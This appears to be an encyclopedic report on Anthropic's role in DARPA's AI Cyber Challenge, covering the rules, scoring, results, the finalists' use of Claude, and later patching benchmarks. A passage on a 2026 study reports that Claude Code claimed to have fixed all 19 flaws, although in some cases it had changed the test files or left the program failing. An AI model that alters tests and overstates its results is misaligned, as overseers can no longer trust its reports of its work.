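# Anthropic's role in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

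## What the challenge was and what Anthropic provided, 2023 to 2024

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build computer systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025. ARPA-H, a government agency for health research, joined in March 2024, according to the dates on the AIxCC news page. About forty teams competed in the 2024 semifinal, and seven advanced to the 2025 final.

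Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, supplied the competitors with tools and advice, as did Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. DARPA called the four companies "collaborators". They could not compete, because DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) barred any company that had signed a research agreement with the agency in support of the challenge from entering or sponsoring a team.

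DARPA was concerned about open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. At the launch, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation figure that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones and cars to power grids. A flaw in one popular component can therefore affect many systems at once. Repair is also slow, taking 205 days on average for a critical vulnerability, according to a 2021 estimate quoted in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). That estimate came from a news article about vulnerabilities in general, so it is only a rough guide to open source. DARPA wanted to find out whether the new language models, which can read and write code, would let machines repair flaws at scale.

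### Flaws, proofs and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. For example, a program written in C might set aside room for 64 characters of a user's name, then copy in whatever the user types. If someone enters 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, and it may crash the program or let an attacker take it over. The fix can be a single line that checks the length before copying and rejects a name that is too long.

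The standard way to find such mistakes automatically is fuzzing, in which a tool runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and notes which ones make it fail. Many memory errors cause no visible crash, so testers add a sanitizer, a tool that raises an alarm when the program does something forbidden, such as writing outside its allotted memory. An input that sets off the alarm is a proof of vulnerability. In the semifinal, AIxCC required one for every flaw a team wanted credit for, which kept out the false alarms that make many automatic code checkers tiresome to use.

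A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working. The second condition is harder to check, and DARPA ran patches against tests that the competitors never saw. The organisers gave an example of a fix they would reject, involving an error called a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the error, but the program would then keep using more memory until it ran out.

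Each AIxCC team built a cyber reasoning system, which does all of this on its own, from the first look at the code to the finished patch. The organisers planted most of the flaws, which they called synthetic vulnerabilities, so that they could count how many the systems missed. But the software was real, so a system could also earn points by finding a zero-day, a genuine flaw that the maintainers did not yet know about.

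### The forerunner of 2016

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA's programme page, *CGC*, described the hunt for bugs as "still effectively artisanal". More than 100 teams entered, and seven met in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For nearly twelve hours, with no people involved, the teams' machines defended their own computers and probed their opponents' for weaknesses. DARPA (2016) announced that the winner was Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure.

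The organisers of the 2016 contest wrote the software for it. Team Atlanta, which later won AIxCC, describes it in *ATLANTIS* (2025) as a controlled testbed of simplified binaries, which are machine-executable programs supplied without their source code. AIxCC used real open-source projects, with their source code in C and Java, and teams no longer attacked each other. The other big difference, as *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out, was that AI companies supplied language models, a technique nobody had in 2016.

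### What the four companies gave

The White House announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. It named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners that would lend expertise and make their technology available to competitors. It also presented the contest as part of the Biden administration's wider AI policy, a month after seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. Neither the White House nor DARPA put a value on the companies' help that day.

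DARPA later gave its fullest account of the sums, which were modest, in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). For the semifinal, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $5,000 in model credits (prepaid use of their language models), and Microsoft gave credits for Azure, its cloud service. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 for each of the seven finalists, and provided technical support. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, contributed expertise.

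If all 42 semifinal entrants accepted the first offer, Anthropic's share was $210,000, so its credits over the two years cannot have been worth much more than $560,000, compared with a prize fund of $29.5 million.

Other accounts of the money differ. CyberScoop credited all four companies, including Microsoft, with $350,000 each in model credits. Axios reported more than $1 million from each. Cybersecurity Dive gave more than $1 million as the combined total, which fits DARPA's figures of three $350,000 donations, or $1.05 million. Axios may have mistaken the total for each company's share. DARPA's own accounts differ on Microsoft, which DARPA (2025) listed in March 2025 among the donors of $5,000 per team for the semifinal. The August account is later and more specific, and both agree on Anthropic's contribution.

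The credits also differed in what they could buy. Anthropic's credits applied to Claude. Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* describes the company's credits as general cloud credits that a team could spend on Gemini models or other eligible services.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (December 2023) announced that the collaborators would also design some of the software challenges. It is unclear whether Anthropic did so. DARPA attributed the semifinal challenges to "AIxCC subject matter experts", and its two 2025 lists of contributions mention no such work by Anthropic.

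Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, gave the company's reason for taking part on its collaborator page, AIxCC's *Anthropic*. He predicted that language models would open up vulnerability discovery over the next few years in ways that had "never been possible in history". He did not mention repairing flaws, only finding them, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. On Google's collaborator page, AIxCC's *Google*, vice president Royal Hansen instead cited the company's existing uses of AI, such as defending Gmail against spam and phishing.

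### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA first planned to hold a qualifying round in spring 2024 and choose five finalists. It then merged the qualifier into the semifinal and raised the number of finalists to seven. Teams gained access to the companies' resources at the end of March and had to submit their systems by 15 July. Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants, while DARPA (2024) wrote of "nearly 40" systems and The Record reported that 39 teams were left from more than 90. The counts may differ because some of the 42 never submitted a system that ran.

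The organisers built five challenge projects on open-source programs: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from files. They combined each project's history into one large starting version, then added a series of their own changes. Each change was either harmless or contained one planted flaw. To score, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw and name both the change that introduced it and the sanitizer that would catch it. Wrong or duplicate submissions lowered the team's score, to discourage guessing.

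The systems ran without internet access and could reach language models only through a single relay, which DARPA set up to pass requests to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft's AzureML service. Teams could not use models they had trained or tuned themselves, because DARPA wanted to learn what the collaborators' general-purpose models could do. They could choose among the permitted models and did not have to use Claude.

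According to *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, by Trail of Bits, a New York security firm that reached the final, each system had four hours per challenge and could spend $100 on commercial models. Over five projects, a team could therefore spend $500 on all companies' models combined. Anthropic gave each team $5,000, ten times that limit, so teams must have used it mainly to build and test their systems. Trail of Bits had about three months for that work and complained mildly that new rules from DARPA often forced it to redo parts of it (Trail of Bits, 2024).

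Trail of Bits had raised a more serious objection before the semifinal. DARPA had published a draft scoring method for comment in its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), along with a preview of a challenge. It looked as if the organisers would put publicly known flaws back into current software. Trail of Bits warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) that those flaws were almost certainly in the training data of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A system could then score by recalling them and fail on anything new. By April 2024 the organisers had decided that fewer than a third of the planted flaws would derive from existing ones, which reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it.

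Another weakness that Zhang and colleagues identify is that a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved. A system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them therefore had little chance to show its skill at repair. DARPA changed this rule for the final.

Seven teams won $2 million each: Trail of Bits, Team Atlanta, Theori, Shellphish, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain. Together, the competitors found 22 of the planted flaws and one real bug, in SQLite3. The AIxCC organisers explained that a team had to find more than one vulnerability, in more than one class, to place in the top seven.

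### Claude on a semifinal project

DARPA scored whole systems, which combined a language model with fuzzers and other tools, so the semifinal produced no score for Claude itself. The closest substitute is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. It tested language models separately on each of the 14 flaws planted in the Nginx project, which the organisers had made public after the semifinal.

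Their task was narrower than the competitors' because the model did not have to search the whole project or write a patch. The researchers gave the model the source files that contained the flaw and told it which sanitizer alarm to set off. The model then proposed an input. If the input failed, the model reviewed its attempt and tried again, up to 15 times in all.

In the first version of the study, from October 2024, the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet triggered three of the 14 flaws, and the October release triggered two. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro triggered three each. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, triggered 11.

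A revised version from 2025 has higher scores for all of them. The two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored six and seven, Gemini 1.5 Pro four, the two tested releases of GPT-4o five each, and o1-preview 13. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten. The older models had not changed. Ristea and Mavroudis write that they at first had trouble extracting usable answers from the models' differently formatted output, and that they solved this for most models by letting them call the test program directly. That probably explains part of the rise. It also means that a model's score on this kind of task depended heavily on the software around it, which was the part the teams built in AIxCC.

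The researchers argued that the models could not have seen the flaws in training because the Nginx project had only just come out. This argument is convincing for the models of mid-2024 but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. It is also unclear whether any semifinal team had access to the Claude models in the study, because DARPA had planned to fix its list of permitted models by 1 May 2024 and the older of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases came out on 20 June.

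Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at least cheap. A complete run over the 14 flaws cost about $10 with either release, compared with $105.54 for o1-preview. The o1-preview run cost slightly more than a semifinal team could spend on models for one project.

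## The 2025 final and its results

In the final, the seven remaining systems worked on real software for about six days, with no human help allowed. DARPA had first held three unscored practice rounds, in April, May and June 2025, so that it and the teams could find faults in their own software. The scored round opened on 26 June, when DARPA locked the teams out of the cloud accounts running their systems. DARPA announced the results on 8 August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

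### The scored round

Over about 143 hours the organisers sent out 53 challenge projects in seven batches, according to Zhang and colleagues. Of these, 48 counted towards the score. DARPA treated the other five as an experiment, and they came without a harness, the small program that feeds test inputs into the software. The 48 scored projects drew on 24 open-source programs in C and Java, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and software for medical images.

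In 32 of the scored projects, a system received a recent code change and had six hours to find any flaw the change had introduced or exposed. In the other 16, it had twelve hours to search a whole program. Up to eight projects could be open at once, according to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report on its system.

The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, taking ideas from older flaws, so that language models would not have seen them in training. This largely met the objection that Trail of Bits had raised before the semifinal. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's maintainer calls one of the flaws "rather crude". The organisers had added support for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl" [sic] and put a null-pointer error in it.

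During the round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's cloud computers and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* lists this money separately from the development credits that Anthropic and others donated. Few teams came close to either limit. Team Atlanta spent the most, using 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model budget. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model budget.

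### How the points worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set out four ways to score:

- A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6. It had to pass the program's tests and stop every crashing input for that flaw that any team or the organisers had produced, so a fix that blocked only one input was not enough.
- An assessment earned up to 1. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports of the kind that automatic code checkers produce, five of them false, and a system had to judge whether each was right.
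- A bundle earned up to 7. It told the organisers which proof, patch and bug report concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching a bug report. An incorrect one lost points instead.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily over time, falling to half at the deadline. DARPA then multiplied a team's total for each project by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its counted submissions that were correct. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct and about 6% if half were, but the penalty rose steeply below that.

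Suppose a system has twelve hours for a project. It earns 1.75 points for proving a flaw after three hours and 4.5 for patching it after six. Correctly bundling the proof with the patch earns another 3.1, for a total of about 9.4. If the system also submits three useless patches, half of its six submissions are wrong and the total falls to 8.8. With nine useless patches, it falls to 6.4.

Repairing a flaw therefore earned many more points than finding one. A system that instantly proved, patched and bundled a flaw would earn 12 points, even if there was no bug report to match it with, while the proof alone would earn 2.

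### The ranking

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin. It combined researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. The scores and total spending in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The numbers of accepted proofs and patches are calculated from their submission counts and accuracy rates. Trail of Bits (2025) reports the same numbers for its own system, 28 proofs and 19 patches.

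| Team | Score | Prize | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | none | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
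| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. It had about 227 points before the penalty, against 220 for Trail of Bits, but lost 16 because two thirds of its counted patches were wrong. Across all teams, about half of the 202 counted patches were correct.

42-b3yond-6ug's sixth place is odder, since it proved almost as many flaws as the winner. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low placing to a bug in how its system submitted patches, which lost the team most of its patch points. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a core member of the team, explains that its semifinal system had failed completely on one or two projects, so for the final the team chose simple methods and tested them heavily. But it wrote the patch-submission component very close to the deadline, which was "a nightmare for testing".

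Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stability of the systems explains most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta's winning system scored in all seven batches, although it failed without any warning on every project based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up at first, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth batches respectively. The likely cause is a Wireshark project in the third batch that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

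These failures were damaging because some systems had already stopped working when the organisers released many of the easier flaws. Basic techniques could find or fix roughly half of the planted flaws, but many of these came in the third batch or later.

The people who wrote the study have a stake in this conclusion, since they include many members of Team Atlanta, members of two other finalist teams, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. The scores over time clearly show when each team fell behind. The reasons are less certain, because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers and the disk-space explanation is only a hypothesis.

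The winners did not dispute that luck played a role. In the DARPA podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, recalled finding a serious fault in a single line of his system's code six hours before the deadline. Andrew Carney, who managed AIxCC, said in the same episode that the scoreboard reflected what the teams did in the competition but not what their systems were capable of. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of whose methods were best, and even weaker evidence of whose language models were best.

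### What the systems found and fixed

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's corrected figures. They patched 43, or 68% of the total and about 80% of those they found. DARPA's announcement wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". A patch took 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours at the semifinal.

Reports from August 2025 give lower percentages. At the award ceremony, Carney said that 77% of the planted flaws had been found and 61% patched (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), because the organisers then believed they had planted 70. They later recounted and got 63, which raised both percentages, since the numbers found and patched stayed the same. DARPA corrected its announcement, and its partner ARPA-H corrected *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Neither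 agency explained the seven extra flaws in the first count, and DARPA's podcast of 22 September still used 70.

Some of the nine missed flaws were understandably hard to find. Two in curl required an input that had been encrypted or put through similar arithmetic, which language models tend to get wrong when they do it themselves. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one flaw made the program hang so often that the systems could not reach others. Several teams found the seven planted flaws in Apache POI, but none fixed any of them.

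The systems also found zero-days. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches for them. Carney's slides show that all the patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days in ten projects, with 12 patched. Their count is probably better because they worked later and from the organisers' full database, though they do not explain why it differs from DARPA's.

Either count is impressive for about six days of unattended work, and every team found at least one zero-day. But the rules accepted any input that reliably crashed the program through a test harness, and a timeout counted as a crash. Some of the zero-days may therefore be ordinary bugs of little use to an attacker.

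### From 37% to 86%

DARPA presented the final as a large advance on the semifinal, where the systems had found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37%). The improvement is real, but much of it could have come from things other than better language models.

The most obvious change from the semifinal was the model budget, which rose from $500 per system for the whole event to a hundred times as much. Systems in the final also had more time for each project, as many cloud computers as their budgets allowed, and another year of development. Trail of Bits wrote in April 2025 that the changes would bring the systems closer to practical tools than to "academic proofs of concept".

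The task also changed. The organisers dropped the Linux kernel, in which only one semifinal team had found a flaw. They took the final's projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, so that every project arrived in a standard form. At the semifinal, teams had needed a lot of engineering just to run their systems on each program. In the final, a system no longer had to identify the change that introduced a flaw, and it could submit patches for flaws it had not proved.

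However, the semifinal total combined the vulnerabilities found by about forty teams, while the final total combined those found by only seven, so the typical system probably improved by more than the percentages suggest.

The share of discovered flaws that teams patched rose less sharply, from 68% in the semifinal to about 80% in the final. In the semifinal, AIxCC counted 15 patches for the 22 flaws found, 11 of them in C programs. The final's patches faced a harder test, though, because they had to withstand every team's inputs.

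The language models also improved over the year, which must have helped. Measuring how much would require running the systems' parts on a common platform with equal budgets and swapping the models. Zhang and colleagues considered a controlled comparison of the teams' techniques but judged it too expensive.

### What a fix cost

DARPA put the average cost of a "competition task" in the final at $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A reader could easily mistake the $152 for the cost per fixed flaw.

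Carney's slides define the cost figure as the cost per "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. A single flaw that a system found, fixed and bundled would count as three successes.

Even on that definition, the figure looks low. The teams' recorded spending totals about $355,500. Zhang and colleagues count 590 submissions, excluding duplicates, so the average cost was about $600 per submission. Roughly 430 of those were correct, which puts the average above $800 per correct submission.

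Carney's slides list slightly higher total spending of $359,000, which at $152 per success would mean about 2,360 successes. DARPA has not published the calculation, but it may have counted duplicates. That would explain most of the gap, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Dividing a team's total spending by its number of accepted patches gives a better estimate of the price of a fix. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and had 31 patches accepted, or about $3,300 per patch. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 per patch and Theori about $1,600. These figures overstate the cost of patching, because the money also paid for finding flaws and assessing bug reports. They also leave out the two years the teams spent building their systems.

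These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A few thousand dollars is still within the range of bounties that DARPA cited, and a bounty usually pays for reporting a flaw, not repairing it.

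## How the finalists used Claude

In the scored round, the finalists spent more than twice as much on Claude as on all other companies' language models combined. Zhang and colleagues list each team's spending by provider, rounded to the nearest $100, and the totals and percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All models | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
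| Team Atlanta | $20,000 | $6,600 | $2,800 | $29,400 | 68% |
| Trail of Bits | $20,600 | $600 | none | $21,100 | 98% |
| Theori | $3,100 | $8,200 | $200 | $11,500 | 27% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $7,500 | $3,100 | $1,600 | $12,200 | 61% |
| Shellphish | $2,600 | $400 | none | $2,900 | 90% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $700 | $400 | none | $1,100 | 64% |
| Lacrosse | $300 | $400 | under $100 | $600 | about 50% |
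| All teams | $54,800 | $19,700 | $4,600 | $78,800 | 70% |

OpenAI's share of the total was 25% and Google's 6%. Carney's slides put model spending slightly higher, at $82,000, without dividing it by company.

Claude's lead came mostly from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which accounted for about three quarters of the spending on Claude. The other five teams together spent half of their model money on Claude, and Theori spent more than twice as much on OpenAI as on Anthropic. Every team except Trail of Bits spent more on cloud computing than on models, so Claude made up about 15% of the finalists' total costs.

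The finalists used Claude so heavily that the organisers had to negotiate higher usage limits. AI companies limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a customer can process per minute. According to *ATLANTIS*, OpenAI's and Google's standard limits were high enough for a system working on eight projects at once, but Anthropic's were not. The negotiated limits were more than four times Anthropic's standard ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, a team could send 1.5 million tokens a minute instead of the standard 200,000.

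### Three designs

The finalists used language models mainly to write inputs for fuzzers, pick out suspect code, produce proofs of vulnerability and write patches. The three prizewinners divided these tasks between models and older tools in very different ways.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, contained three largely separate bug-finding systems, one for C, one for Java and one for both, so that a fault in one would not stop the others. In the C system, models mainly wrote and altered inputs for the fuzzers. A fuzzer changes its inputs more or less at random, so it can spend hours failing a simple check, such as whether a file has the right format. A model can read the code, work out the format and write a short Python script that generates suitable files for the fuzzer to vary.

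The system for both languages relied more on models. The models guessed the structure of a program's input, and the fuzzers treated the guess as a hint, so a wrong guess only wasted time. Team Atlanta also built agents, which are models that choose their own next steps and use tools. The agents followed the code from the program's entry point to a suspect line and wrote an input meant to trigger the flaw there. The team describes this as a bet on "latent security intuition" in the models.

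Team Atlanta used eight agents for patching, two of them existing open-source tools, and stopped when one produced a patch that passed its checks. The team had planned to divide its model budget almost equally between Anthropic ($21,900) and OpenAI ($20,100), with a clear preference for Claude only in patching. It ended up spending 91% of the Anthropic budget but only a third of the OpenAI budget. *ATLANTIS* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models that the team's bug-finding and patching components shared.

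Trail of Bits gave models much less freedom. Its system, Buttercup, followed a fixed workflow and used them only where traditional tools were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues write that the team avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models would be enough if it divided the problem well. DARPA's award slides list Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 as the models Buttercup used most.

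Buttercup used models to write Python programs that produced inputs for particular kinds of attack, such as path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program access files it should not. The model judged where the flaw might be while it wrote the input, without a separate step for listing suspect code. For patching, one agent diagnosed the cause, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the change and a fourth analysed failures. Buttercup tested its patches against up to 15 crashing inputs, whereas some rivals used only one while writing a patch.

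Theori built its system, RoboDuck, around agents. Theori (2025) describes it as the only finalist with a complete method of producing proofs without fuzzing or related techniques, although it also ran fuzzers. A code checker called Infer flagged thousands of possible bugs, and models sorted the plausible ones from the false alarms. To do this cheaply, RoboDuck used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence. One agent then worked out how to make the program reach the suspect line, and another worked out how to make it fail there.

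According to cr0nu3's *Roboduck LLM Fuzzer Review, How the Theori Team Builds Effective AI Agents*, Theori's RoboDuck ran Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 on the same proof at once and stopped the others when one succeeded. Theori therefore paid for many attempts that did not add to its score.

RoboDuck could also write patches for flaws it had not proved. Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches of this kind. Atlantis could do the same, but the team switched the feature off because wrong patches lowered the score.

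Among the other teams, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain depended most on models to find flaws. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) lists five models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system gave one model up to five attempts to prove that a flaw existed, then moved on to the next model. In the practice rounds, this method produced nearly all of the team's proofs, and ordinary fuzzing produced one or two.

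42-b3yond-6ug found flaws mainly by fuzzing and used models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It proved 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, and spent only $700 on Claude.

That result was possible because fuzzing alone could find many of the planted flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on all 63 flaws in the laboratory, it found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. Six finalists each found seven to 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Triggering some of these required a compressed file, or text that matched an exact pattern, which a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce by chance. The researchers give most of the credit to language models, since few teams had made major improvements to the fuzzers. This is good evidence that models helped, but it does not distinguish Claude from the other models.

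### Why spending is a poor measure

The spending table also does not show how often the systems used Claude. Team Atlanta spent two thirds of its model money on Claude, yet DARPA's slides list three OpenAI models, o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, as the ones it used most. The slides do not define use, but Atlantis probably sent many cheap requests to OpenAI and fewer, more expensive ones to Anthropic. The figures for Trail of Bits fit this explanation. The team counted more than 100,000 model requests, which may have been little more than a twentieth of the 1.9 million that all teams made. But it accounted for over a quarter of all teams' model spending, and nearly all of its money went to Claude.

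Team Atlanta found that small models such as GPT-4o-mini often did better on its tasks than larger, more expensive ones, including reasoning models.

Ranking the teams by model spending gives almost the same order as ranking them by score, with only Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain changing places. Reliability, rather than the spending itself, could explain much of this pattern, because a system that keeps running has more time both to spend money and to score. Theori, which spent the most on OpenAI, had the best score relative to total costs, at 6.6 points per $1,000, compared with 5.5 for Trail of Bits and 3.8 for Team Atlanta.

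A low score could also come from a bug unrelated to the models. Only 23% of the counted patches from all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain were correct. Sheng and colleagues later found that a missing parameter had made some of their programs crash silently, so the system submitted many patches without testing them against the known proofs.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude on the software flaws from the final, running it in a much simpler system than the teams' own. They did not rerun any team's system with another model in place of Claude.

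### Claude on the final's 63 flaws

In this test, Claude only had to write patches. The researchers gave it the proof of each flaw, the sanitizer's report and a record of where the program had crashed. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been available to the teams. Its training data ended in October 2024, before the organisers created the final's challenges.

They tried it in two programs. MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's patching agents, searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Claude Code is Anthropic's general tool for programmers. Each program ran three times on every flaw. MultiRetrieval fixed 31 of the 63 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33; at least one of them fixed 36. Model use cost about $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code.

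Atlantis, Team Atlanta's complete system, also had 31 patches accepted in the final, but it worked under harder conditions than the laboratory agents because it had to find the flaws first and work on several projects at once. In one Wireshark project, it allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and compiling the program took most of that time. MultiRetrieval fixed a flaw from that project in the laboratory, but Atlantis, which contained the same agent, did not fix it in the final.

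The automatic checks accepted many wrong patches from both agents. For 57 flaws, MultiRetrieval produced patches that compiled, passed the program's tests and stopped the crash, but two experts later judged 26 of them (46%) wrong. For Claude Code, they judged 20 of 53 (38%) wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The planted flaw let an attacker use such a link to reach files outside the folder being unpacked. A correct patch would reject dangerous links and leave the others alone. The wrong patch stopped the attack by converting relative links, such as "the file next to this one", into full addresses on the disk. It passed the tests, but the links could break if someone later moved the unpacked folder.

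The more accurate finalists had a smaller share of wrong patches than the laboratory agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to the extra checks in such systems, including tests against several proofs, a short round of fuzzing after the patch and a review by another model. These checks probably helped, but the percentages are not strictly comparable because the laboratory agents tried all 63 flaws, while the finalists submitted patches only for flaws they chose to attempt. Those flaws may have been easier on average.

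Together, the finalists fixed 16 flaws that Claude had failed to fix in either program, but missed nine that Claude had fixed in at least one. A single Claude model with simple software could therefore do much of the repair work if someone else supplied the proof and checked the result. The test included no other company's model, so it cannot show whether Claude was the best choice.

### Claude against other models

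The team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain set up a leaderboard to compare models. Sheng and colleagues describe running their system on one model at a time against 36 challenges from the practice rounds. The system has one hour on one machine and is told which harness can trigger the flaw. This is close to a controlled comparison of the models, but the paper describes only the method and gives no scores.

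Researchers from the same team published results for newer models in March 2026. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC. The researchers put each model into three patching systems: a fixed workflow, a single agent and a group of specialised agents. They also tested Claude Code.

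| System | Flaws fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flaws fixed with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 10 | 12 |
| Single agent | 13 | 12 |
| Group of agents | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Code | 16 | not tested |

GPT-5 gave steadier results and did better in two of the three direct comparisons. The same Claude model fixed between eight and 16 flaws, depending on the software around it. Claude Code had the best result, 16, but the study did not include OpenAI's equivalent tool, so this does not show that Claude was the better model.

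Claude Code also reported that it had fixed all 19. When the researchers ran the full tests, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or Claude Code had changed the test files. The remaining count of 16 may still be too high, because Xu and colleagues judged patches by tests, without the expert review that led to so many rejections in the earlier study.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested five newer models on the final's 63 flaws: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The team combined these with four coding tools in ten setups, and its experts read all 630 resulting patches.

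The best setups fixed about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The real improvement was probably larger, because the 2025 figure combined three runs and the new setups had only one each. The clearest difference between models was the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the OpenAI and Google models had fairly similar results. Opus 4.6 did slightly better in GitHub's Copilot than in Anthropic's Claude Code.

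Even in the best setup, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. For example, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j let an attacker make the program look up an address of their choosing. Many agents restricted the lookups to certain protocols when they should have disabled them. Team Atlanta also had a model choose among patches from several agents. With three candidates, this usually worked at least as well as the best single agent, which supports the team's use of an ensemble in the final.

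These studies gave the agents a proof to start from. A 2026 benchmark from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, required them to find the flaws too. It used 51 flaws from the final and counted one as found or fixed if an agent succeeded in at least one of three trials. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 47 and fixed 42. Those are higher percentages than all seven finalists achieved together, but the benchmark used fewer flaws and did not involve a six-day unattended run.

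The Chinese model GLM-5.1 fixed 35 at less than a fifth of the cost. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 29 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini fixed 28, but both are small, cheap models, while Opus is a large one. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed only 16, the fewest of the five.

By late 2026 the leading models were close together at finding and patching bugs. On 5 November, Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026), which tests these skills and is separate from AIxCC, ranked Meta's Wonder first with 80.4% and Haiku 5.5, the highest Claude model, sixth with 75.5%.

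## What Anthropic drew from the challenge, 2025 to 2026

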